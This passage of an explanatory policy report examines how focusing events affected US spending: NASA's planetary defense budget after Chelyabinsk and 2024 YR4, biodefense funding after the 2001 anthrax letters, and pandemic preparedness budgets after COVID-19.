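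NASA's budget does not include the cost of that work. The laboratories treated it as part of their existing programs, and a spokesperson could not put a value on it. NASA's figures therefore understate what the government did after Chelyabinsk, though the work may have relied mostly on staff and computers the laboratories already had.

NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, almost three years after the Chelyabinsk meteor. Dreier (2023), in a conference paper also titled *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%*, lists the office among the activities that expanded as spending rose, but dates it to 2019. That is too late, since Physics Today quoted the head of the office, Lindley Johnson, in February 2017. Dreier may have combined the office with the separate budget line that NASA created for planetary defense a few years later. The office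 existed before the budget tripled, so it was not simply a product of the larger budget.

In 2017 Johnson told Physics Today that about 250 people in the US worked on detecting and deflecting asteroids, with a budget of $50 million a year. Johnson thought the program needed about $250 million, mostly to build a space telescope. So four years after Chelyabinsk, NASA had a new office and new partners, but only about a fifth of the money that Johnson, the head of the office, wanted.

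### Two spacecraft

The next jump in spending came from the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid that posed no danger to Earth and succeeded in changing its orbit.

Congress began paying for DART before NASA formally proposed it, giving planetary defense $10 million more than NASA had requested in FY2017 and $26 million more in FY2018. Dreier suggests that one reason was to keep skilled staff employed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the mission. The laboratory was finishing work on the Parker Solar Probe and had no other planetary mission of its own coming up.

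Dreier infers this motive from the timing and the location, and members of Congress may also have thought a deflection test was a good idea. Still, Congress added nothing to the request in the year after the 2013 Chelyabinsk meteor injured more than 1,000 people, but added $36 million over two years when there was a mission that a particular laboratory could build. NASA then requested $150 million for planetary defense in FY2019, and DART received $98 million of the money that year.

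The second spacecraft, NEO Surveyor, had a harder start. It is an infrared space telescope that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory first proposed under the name NEOCam. Asteroids are easier to find in infrared light because they glow against the cold background of space. Johnson estimated that ground-based telescopes would need three to four decades to find all near-Earth objects of 100 meters or more, and that NEOCam could reduce this to as little as ten years.

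For years the telescope had to compete for money with missions designed to answer scientific questions, which put it at a disadvantage because its main purpose is to protect people. In January 2017 NASA passed it over for Lucy and Psyche, two missions to explore asteroids. NASA removed the disadvantage by giving planetary defense its own budget line in FY2018, and in 2019 it announced that it would pursue the telescope under that budget line.

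Funding remained uncertain even then. The telescope needed $170 million for FY2023, but NASA asked for only $40 million, and Congress provided $90 million. Dreier attributes NASA's reluctance to its new plan to send astronauts to the Moon instead of an asteroid. Planetary defense was no longer useful to the larger program, so its money went to other projects.

NASA formally committed to building the telescope in December 2022, and its next budget request was much larger. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* gives the FY2024 request as $209.7 million, enough for a launch in 2027 or 2028. The final FY2024 plan provided $255.7 million, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

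### Did events change policy but not budgets?

Dreier concludes from this history that NASA's budget increases did not coincide with shocks such as Chelyabinsk. Events led Congress to order studies and set goals, but spending grew when planetary defense also provided something NASA or members of Congress already wanted, such as a destination for astronauts or work for a laboratory. Dreier advises advocates to present planetary defense as a way to solve an agency's existing problems.

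Spending in 2023 was about 42 times as high as in 2008, or about 30 times after inflation. But the increase was only $134.5 million, and one telescope accounted for about $90 million of the 2023 total. A single spacecraft can make up most of a small program's budget for several years, so the total mostly reflects whether NASA was building one at the time.

The increases between FY2011 and FY2019 support Dreier's account well, and his account also explains why NASA requested so little for the telescope in FY2023. It explains FY2024 less well, because the request for the telescope increased fivefold even though NASA was still planning to send astronauts to the Moon. Pressure from Congress and the decision to start construction seem to explain that increase better. Dreier's emphasis on NASA as the source of growth also fits the early years better than the later ones, because Congress provided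 more than NASA requested in FY2017, FY2018 and FY2023.

Public opinion does not explain the jumps either. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. It ranked first on the list, and sending astronauts to the Moon or Mars ranked last. Pew found similar results in 2018. The public apparently supported the work all along, which is consistent with the popularity of prevention in surveys by Gilens and colleagues, but NASA's budget reflected different priorities.

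The Space Review gives Shoemaker-Levy 9 much more credit, arguing that without the comet, policy on finding asteroids would probably have advanced "far more slowly, if at all". It argues that planetary defense was at best a minor issue for the first 35 years of the US space program, because only scientists and a few officials and members of Congress paid it close attention.

It is hard to accept that the asteroid survey effort might never have happened without Shoemaker-Levy 9, because NASA had delivered a search plan and the House had held a hearing before the comet hit Jupiter. It is plausible that the effort would have moved more slowly. The House passed its first survey requirement within months of the impacts, and NASA built its 1998 goal on the work that followed. Nobody can say how long the same steps would have taken otherwise.

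The comet may also have affected later budgets indirectly. The first survey made a second, more ambitious goal seem possible. The 2005 act set that goal, the NRC estimated the cost of meeting it, and NASA cited the NRC when it asked for its first large increase. Each step made the next one easier, but the increase came 16 years after the comet, and several of the steps had other causes. This is a reasonable explanation of how planetary defense became a recognized duty of NASA, but it explains little about why the money came in 2010 and not in 2000.

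The Space Review's account of Chelyabinsk's effect on spending is weaker because it relies mainly on the order of events in early 2013. The Space Review also expected the increase to be temporary, because the White House had projected a return to $20.5 million. The increase lasted, which shows that the projection was wrong but not that the meteor caused the increase. Dreier's account explains the spending better, but the events had more influence on the goals that Congress and NASA adopted.

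### Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the latest budgets

The asteroid 2024 YR4 caused another alarm in early 2025. Astronomers had discovered it in December 2024, and by February 18 they estimated a 3.1 percent chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032, higher than the peak estimate for Apophis. The asteroid was roughly 60 meters across, large enough to devastate a city. Within about a week, new observations had reduced the chance of an impact to almost zero.

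The next budget request appeared in May 2025, so officials had about three months to respond. They proposed the largest one-year cut in NASA's history, including a 47 percent cut to science. But they requested $304.2 million for planetary defense in FY2026, compared with $296.7 million in FY2024. The 2.5 percent increase over two years was less than inflation. Within planetary defense, the request for everything except NEO Surveyor, including ground-based searches, fell from $41.0 million to $38.0 million.

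Those figures show no sign that the alarm raised spending, though it may have helped to protect the telescope. The alarm was also a weak test of whether such scares raise spending, because the danger disappeared in days and NASA was already building the main tool it wanted for finding such objects.

Congress provided $300 million for NEO Surveyor in FY2026, $33.7 million more than the White House had requested, in a bill that became law on January 23, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The addition is poor evidence of a response to 2024 YR4, because many other NASA programs also received more than the White House had requested. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) shows that Congress broadly rejected the proposed cuts. Congress gave NASA's science programs $7.25 billion, when the White House had asked for $3.9 billion, and nearly doubled the request for the Roman Space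 Telescope, which studies distant stars and galaxies. It also provided $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, a mission to Apophis that the White House had wanted to cancel.

NASA's FY2027 request, published in April 2026, again proposed to cut science by almost half. It would cut planetary science, which includes planetary defense, from $2.54 billion to $1.88 billion. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, found that the request kept NEO Surveyor, the Roman telescope and Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan. All three were close to launch. Two of them have nothing to do with protecting Earth, so their stage of construction explains their survival better than fear of asteroids does.

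Appropriators in both chambers have resisted the cuts. The House committee's bill provides $2.5 billion for planetary science and $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, an amount meant to keep its launch on schedule (Villafranca 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). The Senate bill, released on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began, would give NASA's science programs $7.43 billion, slightly more than in FY2026 and well above the House's $6 billion (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). At that point, the full House had not passed its bill, and the full Senate committee had not scheduled a meeting on its version.

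The House figure for NEO Surveyor is close to NASA's earlier plans. In 2025 NASA expected the telescope to need $266.3 million in FY2026 and $305.5 million in FY2027, a total of $571.8 million. The FY2026 law and the House bill together would provide $583.7 million. NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready. TribLive reports that NASA is preparing for a launch in 2027.

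Spending will probably fall sharply once the telescope is in space, unless NASA starts another mission. NASA's 2025 projections show planetary defense dropping from $346.3 million in FY2027 to $81.0 million in FY2028. A telescope costs much less to run than to build, so the drop would not mean that anyone had forgotten the danger. In 2021 Johnson said that planetary defense had reached about the right level of resources and that the challenge would be to keep it there.

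Funding for continuing work has grown much less than the total budget. The asteroid search received $40.5 million in FY2014. Ten years later, everything in planetary defense except NEO Surveyor received $41.0 million. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so the later sum bought nearly a quarter less.

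## How did the 2001 anthrax letters change US biodefense spending?

US spending on biodefense, meaning protection against the deliberate use of disease-causing organisms or toxins, almost quadrupled in FY2002, which began less than two weeks after someone mailed the first anthrax letters. Most of the increase lasted for more than a decade, so this case fits the pattern of a shock followed by funding much better than the asteroid cases do. The main difficulty is separating the letters' effect from that of the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which came a week earlier and would probably have raised spending on defense against terrorism anyway.

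### The letters

Investigators recovered four letters containing anthrax spores. Two, postmarked September 18, went to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the editor of the New York Post. The other two, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle, the majority leader, and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and at least 17 others became ill.

Leonard Cole describes a slow response in his ten-year review for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Nine people had already caught anthrax by the time doctors confirmed the first case on October 4, but faulty diagnoses and laboratory errors had hidden the disease. Spores leaked from the envelopes into scores of buildings, and at least 30,000 people needed preventive antibiotics.

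The letters meet the classic definition of a focusing event because the attack was sudden, rare and obviously harmful, anyone who sorted or opened mail had reason to feel threatened, and politicians and the public learned of it at the same time. Unusually, some politicians were also targets. Leitenberg (2019), in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, writes that Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly expected to become a victim of a biological attack.

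### Two counts of the money

Independent analysts have added up biodefense spending from agencies' budget documents, and their totals differ because they include different programs. Sell and Watson, in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, give the last figures in a yearly series of articles once titled "Billions for Biodefense". They count civilian programs with a significant biodefense purpose, even if they also have other purposes, and leave out programs useful only to soldiers.

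The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* uses a broader definition that includes military protective equipment and payments to the Postal Service. Both counts exclude money solely for pandemic influenza, which Congress began to provide in large amounts in 2005. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Broader count | Civilian count | New money for Project BioShield (in both counts) |
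|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.33 | | |
| 2002 | 4.97 | | |
| 2003 | 5.60 | | |
| 2004 | 7.21 | | 0.9 |
| 2005 | 9.51 | | 2.5 |
| *2001–2005 together* | *28.62* | *24.37* | *3.4* |
| 2006 | 6.72 | 5.84 | |
| 2007 | 6.22 (estimate) | 5.49 | |
| 2008 | 6.77 (request) | 5.46 | |
| 2009 | | 8.18 | 2.2 |
| 2010 | | 5.65 | |
| 2011 | | 5.73 | |
| 2012 | | 5.56 | |
| 2013 | | 5.86 (estimate) | |
| 2014 | | 6.69 (request) | 0.25 |

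Sell and Watson combine the first five years into one sum, but earlier counts in the same series put civilian biodefense spending at $414 million in FY2001 and about $14 billion over the next three years. That is an average of about $4.7 billion a year, more than eleven times the FY2001 figure. The broader count, which includes military spending, rose only 3.7-fold in FY2002, mainly because it starts from a higher figure. The Defense Department was already spending $734 million a year on biodefense, more than half of the broader total for FY2001, and its spending grew much more slowly afterward.

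*Avoiding the Plague*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, gives a third count of about $8 billion in FY2007, some 330 percent more than before September 11, after inflation. The size of the increase depends on the definition, but under all three definitions spending more than quadrupled within six years.

The peaks in FY2005 and FY2009 are misleading because they include large sums that Congress provided for Project BioShield, a program to buy vaccines and drugs, and that officials could spend over several years. Without BioShield, civilian spending stayed between $5.4 billion and $6.1 billion from FY2006 to FY2013.

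### What existed before the letters

The government had started preparing for bioterrorism in the late 1990s. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had no biodefense research grants in 1996, 36 in 1997 and 95 in 2001, according to its 2005 reply to critics, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding*. NIAID's total biodefense budget grew by 27 percent in FY2001, from $33 million to $42 million.

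If that budget had kept growing by 27 percent a year, it would have reached about $87 million in FY2004, but it reached $1.6 billion. The earlier trend therefore explains very little of the increase at NIAID, whereas earlier plans explained most of the increases in the asteroid cases.

The earlier work helps explain why agencies could use so much money so soon. In September 2001, before doctors had confirmed any anthrax case, Congress's auditing office described research and preparedness programs at many federal agencies in *Bioterrorism* (GAO, 2001). It found that the programs were still fragmented despite efforts to coordinate them, and it raised concerns about state and local preparedness. The Public Health Threats and Emergencies Act of 2000 had already authorized grants to strengthen public health agencies.

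Advocates also had specific projects to show. When President George W. Bush visited Pittsburgh in February 2002 to promote the administration's bioterrorism budget, medical center officials demonstrated a computer system for spotting disease outbreaks. The system dated from 1999, according to KFF Health News' *Bush, Thompson Promote Bioterrorism Defense Funding Request on Visit to Pittsburgh*.

The most influential preparation may have been Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise in which former officials acted out the government's response to an imaginary smallpox attack. Leitenberg, who considers the scenario highly unrealistic, writes that it influenced Cheney, and that Cheney's office was the driving force behind the administration's emphasis on bioterrorism. Tara O'Toole, who developed the scenario, is a good example of a policy entrepreneur, because she had made the case for biodefense to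 people in power months before the policy window opened.

People with opposing views of biodefense compiled the two main counts of spending, and both show the same large and lasting increase. O'Toole later directed the research center that published the civilian spending series. The other count came from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, where analysts disputed official claims about the threat.

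### From emergency money to a higher base

Congress approved the first money before the anthrax letters were discovered. On September 18, 2001, the date of the first letters' postmarks, Bush signed a $40 billion emergency law in response to the September 11 attacks. Congress decided how to spend half of it in a later bill, signed on January 10, 2002. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, puts the amount for bioterrorism at $2.9 billion, including $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance, laboratory networks and hospital capacity.

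The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gained the most. Its biodefense budget rose from $294 million in 2001 to $2.92 billion in 2002, according to *HHS Biodefense Funding*, a White House chart.

The administration then requested $5.9 billion for bioterrorism in its regular FY2003 budget, published on February 4, 2002. KFF Health News describes this as a 319 percent increase, which implies a starting point of about $1.4 billion and apparently leaves out the emergency money from January. With that money included, the increase was closer to 40 percent. The broader count rose again in FY2003, so a one-time emergency sum became the starting point for later years.

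NIAID received its largest increase in that second step. *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (Fauci, 2002) describes a request for $4 billion for the institute, $1.5 billion more than the year before. Congress provided nearly all the extra money. NIAID's biodefense budget rose from $187 million in FY2002 to $1.16 billion in FY2003, and another $371 million for biodefense went into NIH's buildings account.

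President Bush signed the main authorization, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, only in June 2002. It tightened control over laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and authorized preparedness programs, many of which already had money. Congress also funded Project BioShield before authorizing it. It provided $5.593 billion for the program in the FY2004 appropriations for the new Department of Homeland Security, and passed the law establishing it in July 2004. After the Apophis scare, by contrast, NASA received a legal duty to find asteroids but waited years for the money.

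### Separating the letters from September 11

Officials usually attributed the increase to both September 11 and the anthrax letters. NIAID wrote in 2005 that the two events had prompted the administration, with bipartisan support in Congress, to raise spending on biodefense research dramatically. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a ten-year review of the institute's work, gives the same explanation, as does Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* (2002). These accounts strongly suggest that the letters contributed to the increase, but they don't show which event mattered more.

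The timing of budget decisions doesn't separate the effect of the anthrax letters from that of September 11 either. Officials were settling the FY2003 figures in the fall of 2001, within weeks of September 11 and while new anthrax cases were appearing. The January emergency law also came after both attacks.

The government's purchases are more informative. Vaccines don't protect against hijackings, so the letters are the more natural explanation for the focus on disease. The letters clearly led to some spending, including $20 million to clean anthrax from Capitol Hill and $1.27 billion for the Postal Service between FY2001 and FY2005. (The postal total includes $175 million for FY2001, which ended four days before doctors confirmed the first case. That money probably came from the September emergency law.) But the cleanup and postal spending together make up less than 5 percent of the broader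 count for those five years.

Other purchases are harder to trace to the letters. The government spent heavily on protection against smallpox, which was the disease in Dark Winter but was not used in the 2001 attacks. If Cheney's office was as important as Leitenberg believes, it might have pushed for more biodefense after September 11 even without the letters.

An earlier bioterrorist attack on US soil had not automatically brought money for biodefense. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh cult used salmonella to try to influence a local election in Oregon. Twelve years later, NIAID still had no biodefense research grants. The salmonella attack killed nobody, though, so it was a much weaker shock than the anthrax letters.

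The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters probably strengthened each other's effect on biodefense spending. September 11 made Congress willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on counterterrorism and made mass murder by terrorists easy to imagine. The letters showed that someone could obtain a deadly biological agent and use it in the United States. Biodefense spending would probably have grown more slowly without the letters. If the letters had come without September 11, their five deaths might have led only to safer mail and a modest increase in research. Nobody has a good way to estimate either outcome, so the whole increase should not be attributed to the letters.

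### Research, laboratories and a guaranteed buyer

Research received more than 40 percent of the broader total from FY2001 to FY2008, counting the amounts requested for FY2008. The largest beneficiary was NIAID, whose biodefense budget grew almost fortyfold in three years, from $42 million in FY2001, by its own figures, to about $1.6 billion in FY2004. The budget stayed near that level until FY2009 and then dropped to about $1.3 billion. Cole gives it as $200 million in 2001 and an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004, which implies eightfold growth, but the $200 million is probably a rounded figure for FY2002.

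Some of this growth came from relabeling. NIAID acknowledged that it had paid for studies of anthrax, plague and similar diseases from its general microbiology budget, and moved many of them to the biodefense budget after FY2003 began. But the institute's total budget rose by $1.27 billion that year, so most of the money was new.

Much of the money went into building and improving high-containment laboratories, where researchers handle dangerous pathogens. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted about $1.9 billion for at least 20 of these laboratories from FY2001 to FY2008. By contrast, efforts to stop people from acquiring biological weapons, such as export controls and work with former Soviet weapons scientists, received less than 2 percent of total biodefense spending.

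HHS also gave grants to state health departments and hospitals and expanded the Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of vaccines, drugs and equipment for emergencies. The stockpile received $474 million in FY2006 and $591 million in FY2011, according to Sell and Watson.

Companies have little reason to spend years developing medicines such as a smallpox drug, because they can expect almost no ordinary customers. Project BioShield addressed this problem by allowing the government to promise, before a product was ready, to buy a certain number of doses. To make the promise believable, Congress provided ten years of money in advance, for FY2004 to FY2013.

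The first large BioShield contract failed. In November 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had never successfully made a vaccine or drug. Its vaccine proved unstable, the company missed deadlines, and HHS canceled the contract in December 2006. VaxGen received little of the contract money, but NIH had already given it nearly $100 million for the project.

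Large drug companies mostly stayed away because even a guaranteed order was small by their standards. Smaller firms came to depend on a single customer, the federal government, and one purchasing decision could determine whether they stayed in business. In 2010, SIGA won a contract worth up to $2.8 billion for a smallpox drug. Chimerix, which had developed a competing drug with a $36 million NIAID grant, protested, and the government reduced SIGA's contract to $433 million.

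According to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, BioShield added 11 new medical products to the national stockpile, though the extent of its success is still debated.

### Why the money lasted

The increase easily passes the test of lasting five years. Between FY2002 and FY2007, the broader count grew by 25 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 15 percent. By FY2012, civilian spending was 5 percent lower than in FY2006 and prices were about 14 percent higher, so the money bought roughly a sixth less.

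Several groups had reasons to defend the spending. Universities had new laboratories to run, state health departments had hired staff, and drug companies had products that only the government would buy. Vaccines also expire, so the government has to keep buying them just to maintain a stockpile. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, emphasize political support from Presidents Bush and Obama and leaders of both parties in Congress, who all made these programs a priority.

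Having many beneficiaries did not protect every program. The Obama administration's FY2014 request for state and local preparedness was 30 percent below the FY2002 level before adjusting for inflation, and its request for the Hospital Preparedness Program was 46 percent below FY2006. Every state has hospitals and health departments, so if local interests alone decided budgets, these programs should have been among the safest.

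BioShield's advance funding also offered only partial protection. By the end of FY2011, Congress had canceled or moved more than a quarter of the original $5.593 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Some of the moved money went to pandemic influenza and basic research. The rest of the original sum remained available without a new vote each year, which probably helped sustain BioShield after public attention to anthrax had faded.

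Another likely reason is that biodefense money also paid for other things. Sell and Watson classified 88 percent of the FY2014 request, or $5.86 billion of $6.69 billion, as serving both biodefense and other purposes. For example, a hospital that can handle a wave of anthrax patients can also handle earthquake victims. Legislators who doubted that terrorists would attack with germs could therefore still support most of the budget.

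### Criticisms and replies

Sell and Watson's list of BioShield purchases gives some support to the objection that the government prepared for a repeat of the last attack. Through FY2012 the program committed about $2.7 billion to products, not counting VaxGen's canceled anthrax vaccine. About 44 percent went to anthrax vaccines and treatments, 36 percent to smallpox, 18 percent to botulism and the rest to radiation. If VaxGen had succeeded, anthrax's share would have been nearly 60 percent.

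Still, more than half of the purchases protected against something other than anthrax. NIAID lists anthrax, smallpox and botulism among the diseases that pose the gravest threat, so the government might have bought medicines for all three even without the letters. The research program was broader and covered more than 50 organisms. Critics said it spread money over too many unlikely weapons, when antibiotics and other medicines that work against many diseases would have been more useful.

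Microbiologists had a different complaint, that NIH had diverted money from more important work. Miller's *Bioterrorism Research* reported early on that Stanley Falkow of Stanford University was "very upset" about the new focus. In March 2005 more than 750 researchers signed an open letter of protest in *Science*. The letter reported that NIAID grants for studying ordinary model microbes had fallen by 41 percent, from 490 in 1996–2000 to 289 since 2001, while grants that mentioned likely bioweapons had risen from 33 to 497.

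NIAID replied that the critics had compared a five-year period with one of four and a third years, and had looked at grants from only four review panels. In FY2004, 30 panels reviewed grants in the field. Leaving out most of them is the more serious problem. The difference in length between the periods explains only a modest part of the fall, because a period 13 percent shorter should contain about 13 percent fewer grants.

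The institute also pointed out that its budget for other research had grown by more than half between FY2000 and FY2005. It said the administration had already decided to spend the extra $1.5 billion on biodefense, and would otherwise have given it to the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security. If so, the new money was never available for ordinary microbiology. But NIH's whole budget was growing quickly in those years, so the increase in other research does not show that biodefense took no money from it. Cole notes that an independent attempt to settle the dispute found the numbers too convoluted for a clear answer.

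More laboratories also meant more places where an accident could happen. Cole reports that the United States had 15 laboratories of the highest safety level planned or in operation by 2007, three times as many as in 2001. Estimates for the next level down, where researchers work with anthrax, rose from about 20 to between 200 and 1,400 or more. The range is so wide partly because some people count laboratories and others count institutions. No national authority could require a single counting method or a common security standard.

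The number of people with access to the most dangerous biological agents rose from about 700 before the letters to more than 14,000 in 2008. That year the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender. Ivins had worked on anthrax for decades at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the kind of program that the government expanded in response. Ivins died by suicide before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court judged the evidence.

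Cole accepts that the growth in laboratories and staff created risks, but considers it an exaggeration to say that this growth made the country less safe overall. Ivins was a respected veteran, so new workers were not necessarily the main danger. He also had a long history of mental illness, which his superiors missed partly because they relied on employees to report their own problems. Better screening would address that risk at far less cost than closing laboratories.

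Leitenberg argues that if a trained US scientist with access to the right strain sent the letters, as the FBI concluded, they are poor evidence of what a foreign terrorist group can do. In 2001 they had seemed to show that terrorists could make and use anthrax. Al-Qaeda did try to develop anthrax between 1997 and 2001 but never obtained a deadly strain. One of its leaders wrote in 1999 that the group had become interested only because Americans kept saying how easy such weapons would be to make.

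The spending figures give some support to the suspicion that officials were not simply responding to evidence. If they had raised spending because the letters changed their estimate of the terrorist threat, the FBI's announcement should have led them to reconsider. Yet civilian spending, excluding BioShield, stayed fairly steady, at $5.5 billion in FY2008, $6 billion in FY2009 and about $5.7 billion in each of the next two years. By then, however, most of the programs had other justifications, including natural epidemics, so officials may have reconsidered the threat without cutting the total.

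Others think the danger of bioterrorism justified the spending regardless of who sent the letters. In December 2008, a commission created by Congress warned that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction within five years, most likely a biological one. No terrorist group carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in that time, but one wrong forecast is weak evidence about a rare event. Cole argues that the absence of recent attacks doesn't prove the danger is small, since governments still take the nuclear threat seriously even though nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The commission also cited advances in biotechnology, which could make future attacks easier even if past groups were incompetent.

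The best argument for biodefense spending to people who doubt the threat is that it has other benefits. NIAID used biodefense money to study tuberculosis, influenza and SARS, all of which kill people even without a terrorist attack. But the 88 percent figure for FY2014 measures what programs were meant to do, not what they achieved. This overlap between biodefense and other health goals also makes it harder to tell how much spending the letters caused. Of the $78.8 billion in civilian funding from FY2001 to FY2014, only $13.9 billion was for programs devoted entirely to biodefense. Some of the rest might have been funded as ordinary public health spending without the attacks.

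Some programs disappointed even supporters of biodefense. BioWatch, a $534 million system of air samplers in more than 30 cities, took 10 to 34 hours to produce results because technicians had to collect the filters and take them to a laboratory. In 2010 the same congressional commission gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly enough to prevent mass casualties. Nine years of high spending had produced research, buildings and stockpiles, but not the rapid response that was missing when the first anthrax cases appeared.

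### Project BioShield in 2026

Congress has kept funding BioShield beyond its original ten years, even as public memory of the letters has mostly faded. It provided $825 million in FY2025 and $850 million in FY2026, according to the *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that runs the program. The original appropriation averaged about $560 million a year. Consumer prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, the middle of that first decade, so the FY2026 amount buys about as much as the original average did.

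For FY2027 the White House requested $725 million, a cut of 15 percent. ASPR says the money would still buy the highest-priority medicines against every threat that the Department of Homeland Security has identified. The request would also end grants under the Hospital Preparedness Program, which received $240 million in FY2026, about half its funding twenty years earlier.

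## What did COVID-19 do to budgets for pandemic preparedness?

Congress spent trillions of dollars on the COVID-19 emergency but raised the regular budgets for pandemic preparedness only modestly. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress did not fund the plan. The core budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, grew by about a fifth in two years and then stopped growing. Budgets for developing and storing vaccines and drugs did somewhat better. Regular spending rose by a much larger proportion after the anthrax letters, which killed five people, than after COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans.

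### Relief spending and preparedness spending

Between March 2020 and March 2021, Congress passed six laws that provided about $4.6 trillion in response to COVID-19. Most of the money supported households, businesses, unemployed workers, and state and local governments. Very little of this response spending was for preventing another pandemic.

Preparedness spending is tiny compared with the relief total. According to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), four federal health agencies received $6.7 billion in FY2025 for medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and devices for health emergencies), or about one-seventh of 1 percent of the relief total. That figure leaves out most grants to hospitals and state health departments, but the share would still be well under 1 percent if they were included.

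Most of the money that went to public health agencies was also for the response. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) reports that CDC had received $25.2 billion from the COVID-19 laws by April 2024 and had managed more than $40 billion in other grants. CDC's core budget is about $9 billion a year, so a total that includes the emergency money rises and then falls sharply, even though neither change happened to CDC's regular programs.

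Some spending on the COVID-19 response also helps prepare for future pandemics. The US government put about $18 billion into Operation Warp Speed, its program to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly, and the companies involved learned things that would help in another pandemic. The last relief law, the American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021, also included money for general public health work. CDC combined roughly $3.5 billion of it with regular funding to create a grant program for 107 health departments, which can use the money to hire staff and modernize their data systems. CDC expects to award $5 billion over five years. But the grants end in November 2027, and the Congressional Research Service warns that health departments may then have no money to keep the people they hired.

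### Ebola, Zika and "panic and neglect"

Public health specialists call this problem "panic and neglect". An outbreak frightens the public, and Congress passes a supplemental appropriation, which agencies use to hire people and buy equipment. Then the outbreak ends, the money runs out, and the regular budget returns to about where it was, so many of the same weaknesses are there when the next outbreak begins.

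Funding for three outbreaks before COVID-19 followed much of this pattern. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, CDC spent $600 million of emergency money on its own response and gave $1.4 billion to state and local health departments. In December 2014, as Ebola spread in West Africa, Congress gave CDC $1.771 billion. In September 2016, it gave CDC $394 million for Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects.

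The Zika money also came late. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion across the government in February 2016. More than seven months later, after most of the summer's mosquito season, Congress provided $1.1 billion. In the meantime, the administration moved almost $600 million from other accounts, mostly unspent money for Ebola work.

None of these outbreaks produced a lasting rise in CDC's regular funding. From FY2011 to FY2021, its core budget stayed mostly between $6.5 billion and $8 billion before adjusting for inflation. The Congressional Research Service notes that overall public health capacity sometimes rose and fell with emergency funding. A health department that hires ten epidemiologists with a two-year grant, for example, has to find another way to pay them in the third year or let them go.

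Congress tried to fix part of the problem in FY2019 by setting up the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, which CDC can use at the start of an outbreak without waiting for a supplemental appropriation. An older fund for public health emergencies had received no new money for many years, and its balance is now $56,508. The newer fund had $541.3 million available in March 2026.

Even the new fund depends heavily on emergency funding. Two COVID-19 supplemental spending bills in 2020 provided $600 million, while its regular appropriations have ranged from $10 million to $85 million a year and total $275 million.

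### From $65 billion to $2.7 billion

The Biden administration made its first large preparedness proposal on March 31, 2021, as part of a plan for infrastructure and jobs. It asked for $30 billion over four years for stockpiles, vaccine research, domestic manufacturing and other measures. Congress left this money out of the bipartisan infrastructure law it passed in November. President Biden had signed the last big relief law, worth $1.9 trillion, 20 days before the proposal. The preparedness money might have passed more easily as a small part of that law than as a separate item afterward.

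In September 2021, the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan proposed $65 billion over ten years for vaccines, treatments, tests, disease surveillance, protective equipment and stronger health departments. Vaccines were the largest item, at $24.2 billion. The aim was to have a vaccine ready for each family of viruses that might cause a pandemic, so that scientists could adapt it when a new virus appeared.

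The White House asked Congress for $15 billion of this sum as a first installment, in a bill that Democrats planned to pass through budget reconciliation, which allows the Senate to approve certain tax and spending measures with a simple majority. According to *Time for Congress to make a down payment*, an opinion article in The Hill by Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put $16 billion in its part of the bill, while senators were privately discussing no more than $8 billion.

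The amount kept falling. *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found only $2.7 billion for pandemic preparedness in the reconciliation bill, by then known as the Build Back Better Act. That was about 4 percent of the ten-year plan. The bill died in the Senate. Democrats passed a smaller reconciliation law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022, but it contained no money for the pandemic plan.

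The White House tried again in March 2022, when its FY2023 budget request asked for $81.7 billion over five years. This would have been mandatory funding, which does not depend on a new appropriation each year. Congress did not provide that either.

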